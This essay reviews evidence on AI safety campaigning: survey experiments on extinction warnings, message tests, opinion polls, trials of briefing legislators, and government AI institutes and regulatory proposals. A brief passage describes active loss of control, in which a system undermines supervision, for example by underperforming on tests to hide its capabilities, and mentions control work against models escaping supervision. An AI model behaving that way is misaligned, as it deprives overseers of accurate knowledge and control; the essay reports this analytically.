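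Participants then rated catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. They later realised that people might be confusing how likely a harm was with how bad it would be. In the second experiment they asked about likelihood and impact separately, and in the last they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

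Warnings about catastrophe slightly raised concern about it. Ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not reliably fall. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing present harms. People in all groups thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophic ones.

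One result, from the second experiment, supported the critics. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, some will seem to succeed by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction, which could easily have been due to chance. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a large distracting effect on readers, but they can't rule out a small one.

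Hoes and Gilardi did not test effects on institutions. Survey respondents can give every danger a higher rating, but newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time for debate. Warnings about extinction might therefore lead editors, legislators and funders to give less attention to hiring bias, even if no reader became less concerned about it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, also treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

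The evidence on institutions is weaker. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for the argument that warnings of extinction distract from immediate concerns, because attention to those concerns has not fallen since talk of extinction became common, and has sometimes grown. But it might have grown faster without that talk. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope and left out bias and privacy, which is roughly what the critics feared. But superintelligence hardly came up in the submissions to the United Nations' dialogue on AI, so it can't have displaced much there.

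### Which warnings do people find most compelling?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction are a poor way to mobilise people, even if they don't harm other causes. On 20 and 21 October 2025, just before the Statement on Superintelligence came out, they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

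The survey used maximum difference scaling. Each person saw four of the messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times with different sets. Unlike an ordinary rating scale, this method prevents people from calling everything important. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did very well, and those about existential risk ranked last.

The scores are only relative, though, so one theme would come top even if none of the 18 messages would get anybody to write to a politician. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the aim as finding which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition, but they did not ask anyone to sign one. They measured which messages people found compelling, which may or may not predict what people do.

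The jobs theme won the test but may be fairly bad at producing political action. Participants in the researchers' own focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. One line about a therapist chatbot that made its user "doubt what's even real anymore" sharply lowered the average for mental health. A better-written warning about extinction might have done better, though the gap between themes was larger than the effect of message style. The paper's summary slightly overstates the result by calling existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics". In the detailed results, it was worst or second-worst for most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

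The test came from three organisations: the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise people over AI; Blue State, a campaign agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All three could benefit if campaigners decide that they need better messages. But Trippenbach and colleagues say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they were unlikely to be biased against warnings about extinction.

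They hope that pressure over jobs and children will lead to general rules, such as testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that the pressure might instead produce only age limits for chatbots. *From catastrophic to concrete*, the Centre for Future Generations' web summary of the paper, omits this caution. It concludes that the strategy "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change", but the message test is not evidence for that.

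### Worry, priority and action

Polls on AI measure at least three things that campaigners tend to conflate: whether people agree that AI is dangerous, whether they consider it more important than other problems, and whether they do anything about it.

Agreement with warnings about AI is widespread. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the one-sentence statement on extinction. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October 2026 that 64 per cent of American adults in an AP-NORC poll held that view. Americans in a September CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), wanted to slow development but not stop it, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban.

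Poll results depend a great deal on the question. The SmarterArticles blog essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in October 2025, 53 per cent of Americans told the polling company YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Four months earlier, 43 per cent had told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. People who expect AI to destroy humanity would normally be concerned about it, so the different wording probably explains at least some of the gap. In the October survey, as Android Central reported, 60 per cent also thought it likely that AI would help solve problems such as cancer and climate change, so at least 13 per cent must have given both answers. Some of them may have thought hard about both possibilities, but others may have chosen "somewhat likely" because it is an easy answer to almost any prediction.

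A change in wording can therefore look like a change in opinion. In September 2026, 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Setting this beside YouGov's 43 per cent would suggest a huge rise, but the pollsters asked different questions. It is safer to compare answers to the same question over time, as in these three American series:

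| Question | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | – | – | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 36% (November–December) | 37% (March), 43% (June) | – |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | – | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |

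General concern about AI rose sharply between 2022 and 2023 and then levelled off. Worry about extinction fell and then recovered, but did not clearly exceed its early 2023 level. The first row comes from Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) and the last from Gallup (2026). For the middle row, YouGov first asked the question in April 2023 and repeated it that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs reported the 2024 figure, and YouGov (2025) gives both 2025 figures.

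There is much less evidence on how people rank AI against other problems. Ortutay and Sanders report that about 8 in 10 Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and most also considered the environment and economic growth highly important, but respondents didn't have to choose among these goals. In a June 2025 Seismic Foundation survey of about 10,000 people in five Western countries, respondents placed AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In Britain, the issues people named most often in June 2026 were the cost of living, the health service and the economy, according to the national statistics office (ONS, 2026). The Seismic and ONS surveys predate the burst of warnings in September 2026, so AI may rank higher now.

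People who worry about AI mostly keep using it. In April 2026, 37 per cent of Americans told YouGov (2026) that they used AI tools at least weekly, up from 32 per cent the previous June, although 75 per cent wanted more regulation. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42 per cent of people in a British study deliberately limited their use, but largely because of concerns about privacy and security.

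Using a chatbot is weak evidence that someone's fear of AI is insincere. One person who gives up ChatGPT does almost nothing to reduce the risk of extinction, so someone can reasonably fear AI and still use it, just as a motorist can want stricter climate laws and still drive to work. Votes, donations and letters to politicians would be better measures, but these polls didn't ask about them. Hoes and Gilardi invited participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their main article doesn't report how many signed.

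### How much did the campaigns contribute?

The largest change in the table came between Pew's surveys in 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT was released around then, followed by the pause letter and the statement on extinction, so the surveys can't separate the effect of the product from that of the warnings. Pew's figure then stayed within two points for three years, while campaigners published books, scenarios and videos.

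The first reading on YouGov's question, 46 per cent, came shortly after the pause letter but before the statement on extinction. Six months after the statement the figure was 43 per cent, and a year later it was 36 per cent. The statement therefore had no visible lasting effect on this measure, though worry might have fallen further without it.

The rise from 37 to 43 per cent between March and June 2025 could reflect the publication of *AI 2027* in April, but the poll's margin of error was about four points. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society had been rising since December 2024, before the scenario was published, so people seem to have been turning against AI more generally. Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the Statement on Superintelligence came out after June 2025. In April 2026, 46 per cent expected a negative effect on society, about the same as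 the 47 per cent of the previous June.

Expectations about jobs have changed more clearly. The share of Americans who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a rise from 56 to 70 per cent in less than a year. Workplace use of AI and news of layoffs probably contributed more to these increases than warnings about extinction did.

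News of particular incidents also seems to get more attention than statements by experts. Trippenbach and colleagues compared worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the May 2023 statement but stayed very low, and an international summit on AI safety that November hardly affected them. There were far more searches about suicides linked to chatbots after the death of a Californian teenager made the news in August 2025, and searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably for the first time. Search data are a rough guide, since people can worry about extinction without searching for it. But a pollster in a discussion at The Argument, an American magazine, similarly feared that only a crisis would make AI matter more to voters.

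Warnings can probably change the minds of people who listen to them for an hour. At a Harvard event in March 2026, Soares gave a short talk based on his book and answered questions and objections, and Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them.

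It was a favourable test, however. People had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and about half of the audience is missing from the results. Soares, the speaker, co-wrote both the book and the study. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group and did not ask again weeks later, so the change may have faded. They emphasise that the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but people chose from seven broad ranges, and 61 per cent gave the same answer before and after.

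Concern has also begun to divide along political lines. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives worried about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, 61 per cent of liberals and 44 per cent of conservatives did, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If warnings alone had caused the rise, one might expect worry to have grown in both groups, unless the warnings mainly reached liberals. Party politics is at least as plausible a cause, because President Trump has opposed slowing AI down and people often follow the politicians they already support. A campaign that needs votes from both parties has reason to worry about this split, even if its total support is growing.

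The events of September 2026 make it even harder to separate the effects of campaigns from the effects of news. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and publicly accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, according to SmarterArticles. Days later, a senior safety researcher at one of the largest AI companies put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. Leaders of AI companies also called for a slowdown that month. These warnings were major news stories, but earlier books and essays may have persuaded some of the people who gave them to worry about AI. If so, the earlier campaigns could have influenced public opinion through a few insiders, and polls of the public would not reveal that influence.

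## Do policymakers use research when researchers bring it to them?

Researchers can also take their findings directly to lawmakers and officials, without waiting for public opinion to change. The effect is easier to test than that of a book or an open letter, because an experimenter can brief some politicians but not others and compare what they do afterwards. Several teams have run such trials, mostly on child welfare, public health and taxes.

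### What it means to use research

Politicians use research in different ways. Instrumental use is when a finding helps them decide on a specific measure. Conceptual use is when research changes how they understand a problem, whether or not a decision follows. Tactical or political use is when they cite research to defend a position they have already taken.

Suppose researchers tell a senator's staff that a chatbot's safeguards weaken in long conversations. The use is instrumental if the senator drafts a bill that makes companies test long conversations, and conceptual if the staff start to ask how long people talk to chatbots. It is tactical if the senator already wanted to keep chatbots away from children and cites the finding in a speech. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Using Research* also lists process use, in which people change how they think or work because they took part in research.

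Instrumental use, which researchers tend to hope for, may not be the most common kind. Carol Weiss, who worked extensively with the American government, described seven meanings of research use in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979). In a 1977 article, she wrote that officials "use research less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems" (quoted in *Carrie Conaway recommends "Research for policy's sake"*). This conceptual use is hard to measure because it may affect many decisions slightly, some of them years later.

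It is hard to prove that policymakers use research tactically, to support positions they already hold. The Journalist's Resource reports on an analysis of 25 years of American policy documents, which found very little overlap between the studies that Democrats and Republicans cite in congressional committees and think tanks. Each party may be looking for studies that agree with it, or the parties may care about different subjects.

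### A trial in Congress

Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, reported the first randomised trial of a way to increase Congress's use of research. They tested the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a programme based at Pennsylvania State University, in child and family policy, randomly assigning 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers to the programme or a control group.

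The programme's staff first ask congressional aides what they are working on and what they need to know. They then find researchers who study those subjects, train them in how Congress works and what counts as lobbying, and take a small group to meet the aides. Afterwards the researchers answer requests, such as for a fact sheet, testimony at a hearing or comments on a draft bill. The researchers do not lobby, and the programme wants them to act as honest brokers in Pielke's sense. In the trial, control offices got publicly available research materials, and control researchers got ordinary training materials.

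About six months later, aides in the programme valued research for understanding problems 7 per cent more than aides in the control group did. The groups did not clearly differ in how much they valued it for deciding particular measures or for defending positions. Offices in the programme did not introduce more bills on children and families than control offices did, but about 23 per cent more of them introduced at least one such bill with research language in it, and about 21 per cent fewer introduced one without it.

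The 7 per cent is fairly weak evidence. Some aides may have given polite answers to a team that had just arranged useful meetings for them. The result was only just statistically significant and was one of three comparisons. Two of the trial's co-authors, Guillot-Wright and Oliver, came to a different conclusion in *Improving the Influence of Evidence in Policy Creation*. After observing 24 of the meetings and interviewing aides and researchers, they found that aides' attitudes to evidence had not changed.

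Aides told Guillot-Wright and Oliver that they liked having someone bring them reliable data, including articles behind paywalls. But many found meeting several researchers at once overwhelming or confusing. Although the programme had hoped that aides and researchers would form lasting relationships, their contact was mostly short-term, and aides turned to the programme's own staff instead. One researcher wondered whether the work simply got lost once it reached Congress.

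Coders measured the effect on bills from the bills' text rather than from aides' survey answers, but research language is a poor measure of a law's quality. They counted any bill that referred to scientific evidence, summarised studies or called for new ones. They would therefore count a bill that ordered a study of foster care even if its sponsor had read nothing about foster care, but miss one that copied a proven programme without citing anything. A sponsor might also add a citation only to defend a position. The trial also counted bills that members introduced, most of which never become law.

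*To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, an article by Crowley and Scott in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, reports that over 30 years, federal bills on behavioural health were more than three times as likely to become law if they explicitly referred to scientific evidence. But an experienced office with plenty of staff is probably better both at finding studies and at getting bills passed, so the citations may have contributed little. Even if they did help, a bill that passes is not necessarily a good one. To find out whether the programme led to better laws, someone would have to follow the laws for years and see whether children were better off.

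### Emails to state legislators

Much of the same team also tried a cheaper method, called SCOPE, during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) randomly chose three-quarters of about 4,050 American state legislators on health committees to receive up to 75 emails over about a year. Each email linked to a short summary of research on a subject such as mask wearing, drug use or violence. The sender was named as a researcher who had worked on the summary and who offered to answer questions. On average, each mailing led to two substantial exchanges, such as a request for a meeting.

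Scott and colleagues then searched the legislators' social media posts about COVID-19 for roughly 200 research phrases. Legislators who got the emails wrote 24 per cent more posts containing such phrases. They wrote 67 per cent more posts that mentioned data or statistics, and 28 per cent more that used research-based concepts such as risk factors.

The effect was tiny in absolute terms. Over 16 months, legislators in the email group wrote an average of 1.59 such posts, compared with 1.36 in the control group. About 70 per cent of legislators wrote none, and the emails did not clearly make legislators more likely to write any. The emails also had no clear effect on how often legislators used research to describe a problem, propose a solution or discuss methods. Scott and colleagues did not check whether the posts were accurate, so a post that misused a statistic counted as much as one that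 used it well.

Legislators in the email group wrote 69 per cent fewer posts about producing or sharing new knowledge than those in the control group. (The paper's abstract says 31 per cent fewer, but its results show that the rate was 31 per cent of the control group's.) Scott and colleagues suggest that legislators who were already receiving plenty of research saw less need for more. That would be a drawback for a field that also wants research funding, though such posts were rare in both groups.

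The format of the material may matter less than one might expect. In *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*, Dodson, Parks and colleagues (2024) showed each of 331 local politicians one of four briefs on how zoning rules affect obesity. One used stories, another presented risks in simple figures and graphics, a third did both, and the fourth was a conventional plain-language summary. No version did significantly better than the others. However, fewer than one in twenty of the invited politicians completed the survey, and those who did were probably more interested in research than most.

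### Brazilian mayors

Better evidence of instrumental use comes from *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), which measured whether Brazilian towns adopted a policy. At a 2016 convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors, the researchers randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. A local instructor presented studies in which reminder letters got more people to pay their taxes. The instructor also took questions and handed out a printed summary. About 38 per cent of the invited mayors came.

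Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers phoned the town halls without knowing which mayors had received an invitation. In the control group, 32 per cent of towns sent reminders. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points.

Hjort and colleagues compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they hadn't, because the mayors who chose to attend may already have been keener on collecting taxes. They attributed the difference to the 38 per cent of invited mayors who attended, so an effect of 10 points among them means a rise of only about 4 points across all the invited mayors (0.38 × 10). The true effect of attending could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 20 points. But tax officials, who had less reason than the mayors to please the researchers, reported much the same increase.

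In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 officials, most of them mayors, to guess how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores, and then showed many of them the result of a real study. On average, officials moved about a third of the way towards that result:

new estimate ≈ old estimate + ⅓ × (study result − old estimate)

An official who expected a gain of 6 points and then read about a gain of 12 would settle on about 8. Officials gave more weight to larger studies, and on average they were no more resistant to results that contradicted their views than to other results. About a quarter did not change their estimates at all.

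Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that the tax letters were an easy case. The letters were cheap, simple and uncontroversial, and a trusted association of Brazilian towns hosted the session. The mayors might also have adopted the letters if someone had recommended them without mentioning any studies.

### Why some briefings work

People who write about briefing politicians usually recommend short, timely material and personal contact. The trials are consistent with this advice, but each tested several things at once, so they can't show which part mattered. *Research evidence communication for policy-makers*, a literature review, found that brief, targeted messages were the method cited most often, and that most methods appeared in only one study.

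In all three programmes, politicians or their staff had already said what they wanted. The congressional aides had told researchers what they needed, and SCOPE chose its subjects from conversations with legislative staff. The Brazilian mayors had said they wanted more tax revenue. Long relationships seem less important, at least for simple policies, since the mayors received only a briefing of less than an hour and a leaflet.

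Personal contact may help most when a decision is close. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information*, tested this in an American state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met about 75 legislators, briefing each on four bills chosen at random (*Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, Niskanen Center). Scott and colleagues cite his finding that legislators were 60 per cent more likely to support a bill if they had been briefed on it. Zelizer was working for a group of legislators at the time, which probably made others more willing to listen to him.

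Governments often fail to act on good evidence, even when they helped to produce it. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials of nudges, which are small changes to how a city communicates with residents. The cities adopted the nudge after only 27 per cent of the trials, and the strength of the evidence did not strongly predict which nudges they adopted. They were more likely to adopt a change to an existing message than to introduce a new one, even when the new message was electronic and cost nothing to send. An earlier version of the paper (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2022) reported that both experts and practitioners had overestimated how far cities would follow the evidence.

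### Would this work for a young field?

These trials mostly brought established research to people who were already aware of the problem. A congressional aide who covers child welfare knows about child abuse, and a mayor knows when taxes are going unpaid. AI safety researchers may have to explain a danger that officials have never considered, using evidence that other scientists dispute.

Nobody can tell a senator how much a proposed law would reduce the risk of losing control of AI, whereas the instructor in Brazil could tell mayors that reminder letters raised tax payments by about 12 per cent. The Brazilian officials' preference for larger studies suggests that at least some politicians would notice the lack of such an estimate. Disagreement among experts also makes it easier to use research tactically, because an office can invite whichever expert shares its view. An honest broker would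 explain the disagreement, but that is hard to do on one page.

Starting from politicians' own questions poses another difficulty for AI safety researchers, because an aide today is probably more likely to ask about children's use of chatbots or about faked images than about superintelligence. Researchers who answer such questions well may earn some trust, but none of these trials tested whether politicians and their aides will then listen to a warning they did not ask for. More encouragingly, a field with an unfamiliar problem mainly needs policymakers to use its research conceptually at first, to understand the problem, and this was the only kind of use that aides in the congressional trial came to value more.

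One experiment that did concern AI is reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023). In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group got only background on the think tank. Compared with the control emails, stories increased engagement by 34 per cent and expert information by 28 per cent. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about economic competition.

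*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) adds that offices in states with no AI laws yet were significantly more likely to respond. Unfamiliarity may therefore make politicians more curious, which would help a young field. But "engagement" meant clicking on a link, or signing up for or attending an online seminar. The experiment did not measure whether legislators believed what they read or used it in a law. A story about facial recognition, which had already harmed identifiable people, may also be easier to tell than one about a future loss of control.

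Who delivers the research probably also matters. Scott and colleagues cite evidence that policymakers trust university research more than research from advocacy groups and think tanks. Much AI safety research comes from companies and non-profits, and the policy researchers who brief politicians often work at think tanks. Results from honest brokers who were not allowed to lobby are also weak evidence about campaign groups such as ControlAI, which ask the lawmakers they brief for public support.

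Politicians may not stay open to an unfamiliar subject, either. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) describes early American AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan and examines how partisan divisions then developed. Legislators were less likely to have a party line on AI to defend when the 2021 emails went out, about a year before ChatGPT's release.

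## What has AI safety gained by working inside government?

Some AI safety researchers go beyond briefing politicians and join or advise the government offices that work on AI. This approach relies on supplying expertise, staff and shared assessments rather than on public pressure. Nobody seems to have tested it in a trial, but outsiders can at least check whether it has changed companies' willingness to open their models to testing, what governments publish, say and spend, and the law.

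### Summits and a shared assessment

In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate quotes the declaration's warning about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This was a clear change in official language, since alignment had until recently been a subject for web forums and technical papers.

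The change did not last. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments reaffirmed their commitments and 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. But France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and the closing statement, which Britain did not sign, dealt mainly with inclusivity and sustainability. Vice President JD Vance told the meeting that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit, so only the first of the four summits had "safety" in its title.

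The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, may be the most durable product of the Bletchley summit. Countries at the summit commissioned it, and *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33 governments back it. The 2025 edition distinguished between passive and active loss of control of AI. Loss of control is passive when people stop supervising a system properly, perhaps because its decisions are too fast to follow or because they trust it too much. It is active when the system undermines supervision, for instance by doing badly on a test to hide what it can do.

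The House of Lords Library used this distinction to explain the subject to peers. It also passed on the report's caveats, including that experts disagreed about whether and when active loss of control would become a serious risk. This is a very good example of what Weiss called the conceptual use of research. The report also shaped the first Singapore agenda, whose contributors included staff from government AI institutes in Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

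British law changed much less. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. In December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said she was thinking about specific areas "rather than a big all-encompassing bill". By January 2026 the government had published no AI safety legislation, although it had helped to commission an assessment and accepted many of its findings.

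### Institutes that test models

Britain also used the Bletchley summit to launch its AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a taskforce that ministers had set up with £100 million earlier that year. The institute tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour and develops ways to reduce the risk. One team works on control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it tried to escape supervision. Another funds research on alignment.

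On 14 February 2025, three days after refusing to sign the Paris statement, UK ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, saying this would reflect its focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Research on loss of control continued, since the institute was describing its control and alignment work under the new name a month later. Like the relabelling of research projects for security funders, the new name probably made the same work easier to defend to those ministers.

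*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December 2026, is a good example of what the institute can now do. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or models practise attacks. Both OpenAI models broke into the network without help in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The test was easier than a real attack in some respects, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

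The institute ran the test with the models' safeguards off, which ordinary customers cannot do. OpenAI had rated both models "Critical" for cyber risk, and the institute said its result supported that rating. This gave officials a second opinion on a company's safety claim, which few officials had in 2023. Because the institute and OpenAI agreed, this case doesn't show whether OpenAI would have changed its rating if the institute had found it too low. The government said in January 2025 that it intended to put the institute on a statutory footing. Until it does, the institute depends largely on companies' willingness to cooperate.

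The American institute started at about the same time with much less money. The Commerce Department set it up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, and in November it and its British counterpart published a joint test of an Anthropic model. In June 2025 it too lost "safety" from its name, when the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it kept its role in testing models.

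The administration later took some steps that safety researchers had wanted. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord encouraged companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, and that the White House had also set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. It is hard to say how much credit the insiders deserve, because the models had become much more capable since Vance's speech and the heads of the companies were asking for a slowdown by then.

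### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

Placement fellowships put specialists in government for about a year. A foundation or charity usually pays, so an office gets an expert it could not otherwise afford. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, places experts on AI and other technologies in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico criticised this arrangement in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Coefficient Giving had funded Horizon fellows working in offices that were drafting AI policy. Critics told Bordelon that people from this network turned lawmakers' attention from present harms to distant catastrophes, and steered them towards licensing rules that would favour leading companies. Some of those companies had ties to the same foundation. The field's reliance on a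 few donors made the complaint more serious, because one foundation could fund the research, the groups promoting it and some of the staff advising legislators on it.

Horizon and its funder replied that Horizon takes no policy positions and that neither of them directs the fellows, who work for the offices that host them. Congress has also used privately funded fellows for decades, largely because it pays for so few scientists itself. These are reasonable answers to the suggestion that fellows take orders from a donor, but weaker answers to the concern about selection. A programme that chooses people who already worry about catastrophic risk doesn't have to tell them what to say, much as Henry Manne's lecturers never had to tell judges how to rule.

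The effect of fellows' work is mostly unknown. Placements are easy to count, but the trial in Congress tested meetings with visiting researchers, not a staff member who stays for a year and helps write the bill. Programmes often have more willing offices than fellows, so they could assign some fellows by lottery and compare the bills produced by offices with and without one.

### Do safety arguments serve the leading companies?

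Regulatory capture normally means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. In disputes about AI, critics who use the term are usually accusing leading companies of exaggerating dangers to get rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Vance suggested this in Paris. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", later accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing".

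Arguments about motives are hard to settle and can be made against either side. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* noted that Sacks had made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. His objection to the November 2026 proposals is stronger than an argument about motives because it would hold even if everyone at Anthropic were sincere.

Dario Amodei, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and now runs Anthropic, published those proposals on 30 November. They have five parts, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, sets out in some detail:

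| Proposal | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess every frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, not just when they sell it |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release or a training run |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with an employee's level of access check that safety practices work as described |
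| Speed limit | Companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help build the next one |
| Pacing | A qualified agency holds back models that reach set levels of capability without matching safeguards |

Sacks replied that these were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He added that the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use. Suppose assessments and audits cost $2 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would hardly notice, but a start-up with $10 million would spend a fifth of its revenue on them. The start-up might sell itself to the larger company instead, though nobody intended that result.

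Much then depends on which companies the law covers. Sacks also attacked a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, the arithmetic operations used to train a model. That is about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ he associated with the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). A fixed threshold covers more companies every year as computing gets cheaper.

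This objection works well against the first three proposals, which involve paperwork, tests and staff. It works less well against the speed limit and the pacing rule, because only a company with one of the best models has much to lose by waiting. It would also be odd for the leader to ask for a power to stop training runs if it only wanted to burden its rivals. A cynic could answer that slowing everyone equally leaves the leader in front.

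Amodei had already answered the general charge in August. He said that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies, and that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of" (Fortune, 2026). Safety advocates also argue that small models can be dangerous, especially ones that anybody can download and modify. That is a fair reason to test some small models, but testing them would make small companies bear part of the cost. A government could reduce this problem by raising the threshold or paying for the tests.

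Sacks would prefer product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker, to a system of official approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Under that approach, companies that want to slow down could simply do so. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and writes that complying with AI laws should not protect companies from being sued (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Liability alone leaves a gap, because a start-up worth $50 million can't pay for a billion dollars of damage and nobody could sue after human extinction.

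Anthropic's own conduct is mixed evidence. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, presumably at some cost, and Amodei says the delay helped staff fix more than 18,000 security issues. But *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) points out that the company adopted a waiting period of only 14 days, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 for everyone. Amodei says the period may get longer.

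Other critics think the company is asking for too little control. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf responds to an essay Amodei published in September by asking whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Amodei had compared the testing organisation METR's monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects that bank supervisors matter only because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. The November proposals would partly meet this objection, if Congress passed them, by giving an agency the power to stop a company.

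### Anthropic's draft bill

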